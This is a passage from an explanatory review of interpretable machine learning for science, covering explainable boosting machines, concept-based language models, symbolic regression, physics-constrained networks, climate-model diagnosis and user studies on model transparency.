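A hydrologist could plot one curve for snow and another for temperature and see exactly how much each adds to a river's forecast flow. With only those two curves, though, the model would predict that a warm week adds the same amount of water whether or not there is any snow. To represent melting, the model needs a function of snow and temperature together, which the hydrologist can draw as a contour plot. Explainable boosting machines, a popular modern type of additive model, build these functions from many small decision trees.

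Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data, with some large exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally, on seven datasets. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree scored within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets, but fell short by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The paper's own network came within 0.07 on all seven, but it counts as interpretable only if the descriptions of its sparse-autoencoder features are accurate.

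*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that an additive network performs about as well as its black-box counterpart. But neural networks and boosted trees rank highest on *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark. Its ratings are based on how often one method beats another, so they don't show whether the margins are large enough to matter to a scientist.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. Methods that explicitly look for sparse models took significantly longer to train, as Rudin had warned they might.

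Models built to be interpretable can still be hard to read. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the contour plots from explainable boosting machines are often too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike replaced each plot with a single smooth bump. The resulting model matched the accuracy of standard additive models on six datasets and came close to that of models with unrestricted pairwise interactions.

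### Images and text

Rudin's example for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, since a sparse rule about individual pixels would not make sense for a photograph. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, the network measures how much the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples, then adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes the researchers built them from.

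The comparison is part of the computation, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. But the network measures similarity in its internal activity, so a person who sees two matching throats can't tell whether the network matched their colour, their texture or the blur of the background.

The most ambitious attempt for text is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe building a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelling more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with them. Just before the output, the model combines vectors for these concepts with a remainder that the concepts don't cover, so the score for each possible word is an exact sum of their contributions. A score of 5 for "insulin", for example, might consist of 3 from a concept for hormones,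 1.5 from one for medicine and 0.5 from the remainder.

Training also solves a problem with deletion tests. Because the model learns to fill in masked words, a mask is a familiar input that signals missing information, whereas most image networks have never seen a grey patch.

Across a thousandfold range of training compute, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the company's own results. They make it seem less likely that interpretable models must be much less accurate, but the exact sum covers only the model's last step, and the layers that determine which concepts are active are still opaque. If the model diagnosed diabetes from a file name containing "T2D", the sum could correctly credit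 a diabetes concept without revealing that the file name had activated it.

### Equations and physical constraints

Symbolic regression tries combinations of variables and operations and looks for a short formula that fits the data. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) used it to recover Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

from 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. A search on the raw trajectories was impractical, because the formula had to account for every body pulling on every other. The researchers therefore first trained a neural network to simulate the solar system, with one component that computed the force between any two bodies. Symbolic regression then only had to find a formula for that component. The method also inferred the masses.

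The formula began as a post-hoc explanation of a network. Once the researchers had it, they could use it to calculate orbits and compare them with observations, so it no longer mattered whether the formula described the network. The project also relied heavily on prior physics, since the design assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion.

The data must also cover enough of the phenomenon. A planet on a circular orbit stays at one distance from its star, so its path alone fits $1/r^2$ and $1/r^3$ equally well with a suitable constant. Data from planets at different distances distinguish the two laws. The researchers also knew the law of gravity in advance. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a related project that found a new formula, which predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures, but it did so in a simulation.

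Researchers can also build a known law into a network. Suppose 10 units of energy enter a column of air. Some of it heats the air and the rest escapes. If the network predicts that 6 units heat the air, a fixed final layer can set the escaping amount to 4, so energy always balances, though the prediction of 6 may still be wrong.

*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test of this idea by Beucler and colleagues, who trained three networks to imitate convection in a climate model. One had no physical constraints, one was penalized in training for breaking conservation laws, and one had layers that enforced those laws. The unconstrained network predicted best in a climate like its training data but worst in a climate 4 °C warmer. A team that tested only in the familiar climate would have chosen the wrong network for studying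 warming.

### Understanding climate models by their components

Physics-based climate models are too complex for anyone to follow every calculation, yet scientists can often find out why one goes wrong. O’Loughlin and colleagues think machine learning researchers should copy how climate scientists do this. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs, which post-hoc methods can show. Component-level understanding requires knowing which part of the model causes a behaviour.

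In the 1990s, several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat north in the Southern Hemisphere, when it should carry heat south, towards the pole. Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the simulated clouds were at fault. They replaced the models' values for the clouds' effect on radiation with observed values, recalculated the heat transport, and got the right direction. An attribution map could have shown that the result depended on clouds, but replacing the values showed that the simulated cloud effect was wrong.

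Researchers did something similar with a neural network that forecasts weather. The network became unstable in forecasts of about ten days, and they suspected a component that used Fourier transforms (sums of waves) suited to a flat grid, which breaks down at the poles of a globe. When they substituted waves designed for a sphere, the network stayed stable for up to a year.

To do this more generally, designers would have to give parts of a network identifiable functions and be able to replace or disable those parts. O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend that climate scientists help build the networks, keep records of designs and past errors, and perhaps run the same tests on models from many groups. For the pancreas, one network could outline the islets and fat cells, ordinary code could measure the distances between them, and a small model could predict diabetes from the measurements. Pathologists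 could then check the outlines by eye.

The approach has limits even in climate science, where components interact so strongly that their effects don't add up. Replacing one component can also improve a result by cancelling an error elsewhere. And if a network's final layer enforces energy balance, we can explain why energy balances, but the rest of the network remains a black box.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

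Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people benefit from seeing how a simple model works. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model (one experiment scaled the prices down to typical American levels). Some saw the model's equation, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment.

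People who saw the two-feature equation were the best at predicting the model's output (forward simulation), and people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst. The two-feature equation was easy to apply because it added \$1,000 for each square foot and \$350,000 for each bathroom. Yet people who saw it followed the model's good predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate.

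The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added \$700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the equation corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The exception was an experiment in which people had estimated every price before they learned about the model. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference between the two groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment.

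The participants were laypeople using one kind of model, and experts may do better. But the result is a reason to be cautious about using forward simulation to test understanding, because people can predict exactly what a model will do and still not notice that it is wrong.

Transparency did help the researchers, who chose the apartment because they could see from the coefficient that extra bathrooms would cause a bad prediction. A clear model lets people find such errors if they look for them, but the participants had no particular reason to look.

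### Readable equations can encode shortcuts

An owner who saw the equation might also wrongly conclude from the bathroom coefficient that a new bathroom would add \$350,000 to the value of an apartment. Apartments with more bathrooms also tend to have more bedrooms and may be more luxurious. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to compensate for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms, so the weight doesn't mean that extra rooms make an apartment cheaper.

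Suppose a team replaced the pancreas networks with the equation "diabetes score = 2 × fat near the islets + connective tissue". If the fat reflected only the surgeons' choice of tissue, the equation would encode that choice but look like biology. It could also give a large weight to a suppressor variable. Rudin mentions a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, and thinks an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. It probably would have, but only because radiologists know that "portable" describes the machine.

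A different readable model might also fit equally well. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that additive models with the same accuracy could contradict one another, and that models with very few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. Such contradictions complicate Rudin's argument that many problems should have an accurate, simple model because the Rashomon set is often large. A large set may well contain several simple models that give incompatible accounts of the phenomenon.

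### When to keep the black box

Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) attributes a stricter version to her, under which the user of a black box must prove that no interpretable model performs equally well. Proving this would be nearly impossible, since a failed search may only mean that nobody has searched well enough. Her milder proposal, that organisations report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, is easier to follow and suits science better. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring what a complex one adds.

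Klein and colleagues could fit an additive model to their direct measurements of islets, fat and connective tissue. If it predicted diabetes about as well as the networks, they could study its few curves instead of the networks' attribution maps. If its AUROC were only 0.75, compared with the networks' 0.956, the networks would probably be using something the measurements missed, and the maps would be a reasonable way to look for it.

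The best case for post-hoc methods in science is in discovery, when researchers may not yet know which features a simple model should use, as with DNA sequences or microscope images. Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she allows that one might exist, and she accepts black boxes as a step in discovery. The work on gravity and the work on knots both used a network this way. For knots, a linear model with one input eventually matched the network.

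Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose certifying the performance of black boxes instead of explaining them to users. Experts in each field would agree on standard tests, document how a system performs under controlled conditions, audit its accuracy in different settings and challenge its outputs. Users could then rely on the system without knowing how it works, as patients do with prescription drugs. Developers would still analyse models to find faults.

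Their objection to post-hoc explanations resembles Rudin's, but they add that an incomplete explanation needs another to describe how it differs from the model, and so on without end. In practice, researchers can stop once an experiment on the model confirms the part they need, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers on two X-rays.

Certification makes sense for a weather forecast or a diagnosis, where people mainly need the output to be right. But it covers only reliability, so a model that uses a shortcut would pass if the shortcut worked at every hospital in the tests. It also can't replace explanation for a scientist who wants to learn about the phenomenon. Certifying the pancreas networks would show that they can detect diabetes, which doctors can already do with a blood test.
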